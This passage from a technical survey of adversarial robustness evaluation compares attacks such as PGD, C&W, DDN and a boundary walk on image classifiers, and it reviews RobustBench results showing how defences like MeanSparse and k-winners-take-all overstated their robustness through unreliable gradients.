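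Brendel and colleagues compared it with PGD and C&W on six networks, after tuning every attack's settings. For the L∞ tests, they chose each radius so that the best attack left roughly half the images correctly classified. The table also includes DDN, a later L2 attack that, like C&W, starts near the image.

| Network | PGD | Boundary walk, L∞ | C&W, median L2 | DDN, median L2 | Boundary walk, median L2 |
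|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, MNIST | 60.1% | 49.1% | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| Provable defence, MNIST | 76.5% | 69.5% | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| Defensive distillation, MNIST | 32.1% | 31.2% | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Adversarially trained, CIFAR-10 | 57.1% | 57.0% | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Adversarial logit pairing, small ImageNet | 53.3% | 42.5% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 51.0% | 37.0% | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

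The first layer of the adversarially trained MNIST network ignores pixels below a threshold, so black pixels have no gradient. Decision-based attacks had already found close L2 adversarial examples for this network, but unlike C&W, they use no gradients and start from a misclassified image. The boundary walk uses gradients and still reduced the median distance from 3.24 to 1.15, so the starting point must account for much of the decision-based attacks' success. It doesn't account for the whole gap to C&W, because DDN reached 1.59 after starting near the original image.

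The 14-point difference on the ordinary ResNet-50 is surprising for a network with no defence. But the network's median L2 distances differ by only 7%, which suggests that many of the adversarial examples PGD missed lay just inside the chosen radius, as they did in the verifier experiments. The 14-point difference would probably be much smaller at a slightly larger radius.

A walk along the boundary can also miss the nearest part of it. In the three-class example, the boundary consists of two separate planes, and a walk that begins on A's plane can't cross to B's. The class of the starting image therefore determines the result, and the nearest image of another class may not belong to the class whose boundary is nearest. Starting from images of several classes would reduce this risk. Marro and Lombardi's tests of this attack showed that its settings matter too, despite the promise that it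 needs almost no tuning.

### RobustBench in 2026

Researchers usually compare defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set out its rules in *RobustBench* (2021). A model must have generally non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and classify images without running an optimisation loop. Models that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without being much more robust. AutoAttack is the standard test, but the leaderboard also lists the best known robust accuracy, which is lower if someone has found a stronger attack.

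AutoAttack prints a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. Croce and colleagues added this check after their experience with k-winners-take-all, where running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one lowered accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two Auto-PGD attacks unless one suspects masking. This takes less than a quarter of the time on the WideResNet they tested, but it leaves out Square Attack, whose extra successes are often the reason to suspect masking.

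In April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for L∞ changes of 8/255 had 99 entries, including one undefended network. For 83 entries, the best known estimate of robust accuracy was the same as AutoAttack's, in some cases perhaps only because nobody had submitted a stronger attack. For another 11, it was 0.01 to 0.13 points lower, and all 11 reductions came from adding MultiTargeted to AutoAttack. AutoAttack already aims at all nine wrong classes on CIFAR-10, so a better ranking of classes, such as MALT's, could save time there but couldn't add a target.

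The remaining five reductions were larger, and all five networks have unusual components.

| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on a WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on a RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MixedNUTS, a mixture of two classifiers | 70.08% | 69.71% |
| Neural ODE block on a WideResNet-70-16 | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% |

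MeanSparse adds an operation to a finished network that removes small variations in its internal features. According to AutoAttack, this raised the robust accuracy of WideResNet-94-16 above the 73.71% it has without MeanSparse. A stronger attack lowered the figure with MeanSparse to 73.10%, the best known estimate, so the apparent improvement was a measurement error. That attack was Auto-PGD with a substitute derivative for the added operation, a remedy Athalye and colleagues had used on thermometer encoding. For the neural ODE, the stronger attack copied perturbations from the network underneath. In both cases the gradient had given the original attack poor directions, which no ranking of classes would have corrected.

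The pattern is the same on CIFAR-100. RobustBench attributes two reductions in robust accuracy to MALT, from 42.67% to 42.66% and from 38.83% to 38.77%, while the robust accuracy of a MeanSparse network dropped from 44.78% to 42.25%. The list is incomplete, since it still gives 36.88% as the best known figure for a WideResNet-70-16 that MALT had reduced to 36.81%.

On standard adversarially trained networks, a well-run PGD attack with a target for each likely class seems to make only small errors, at least at the usual radii. A single untargeted run still overstates robust accuracy by a few points. Serious errors remain when a defence changes the network in a way that makes its gradients unreliable.

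Differences between attacks also depend on how carefully each was programmed. *AttackBench* (2024) gives every attack the same maximum number of passes through the model and scores it by how close its results come to the optimum. It reports that faults in existing code prevent many attacks from finding better solutions or from running at all. The true optimum is unknown for large networks, so the best result from a pool of attacks serves as the reference instead.

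A pool can't reveal an adversarial example that every attack in it misses, but a proof can limit how many such examples there are. One network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard comes with a proof that its robust accuracy is at least 32.24%, and AutoAttack measured 32.64%. Without an attack the network is right on 44.73% of images, so AutoAttack missed at most

(32.64 − 32.24) / (44.73 − 32.24) ≈ 3%

of the correctly classified images that have an adversarial example within 8/255. Tjeng and colleagues had found that PGD missed at least 18% on a different certified network at the same radius. Both networks were trained to make such proofs possible, and no comparable bound exists for the most robust networks on the leaderboard.
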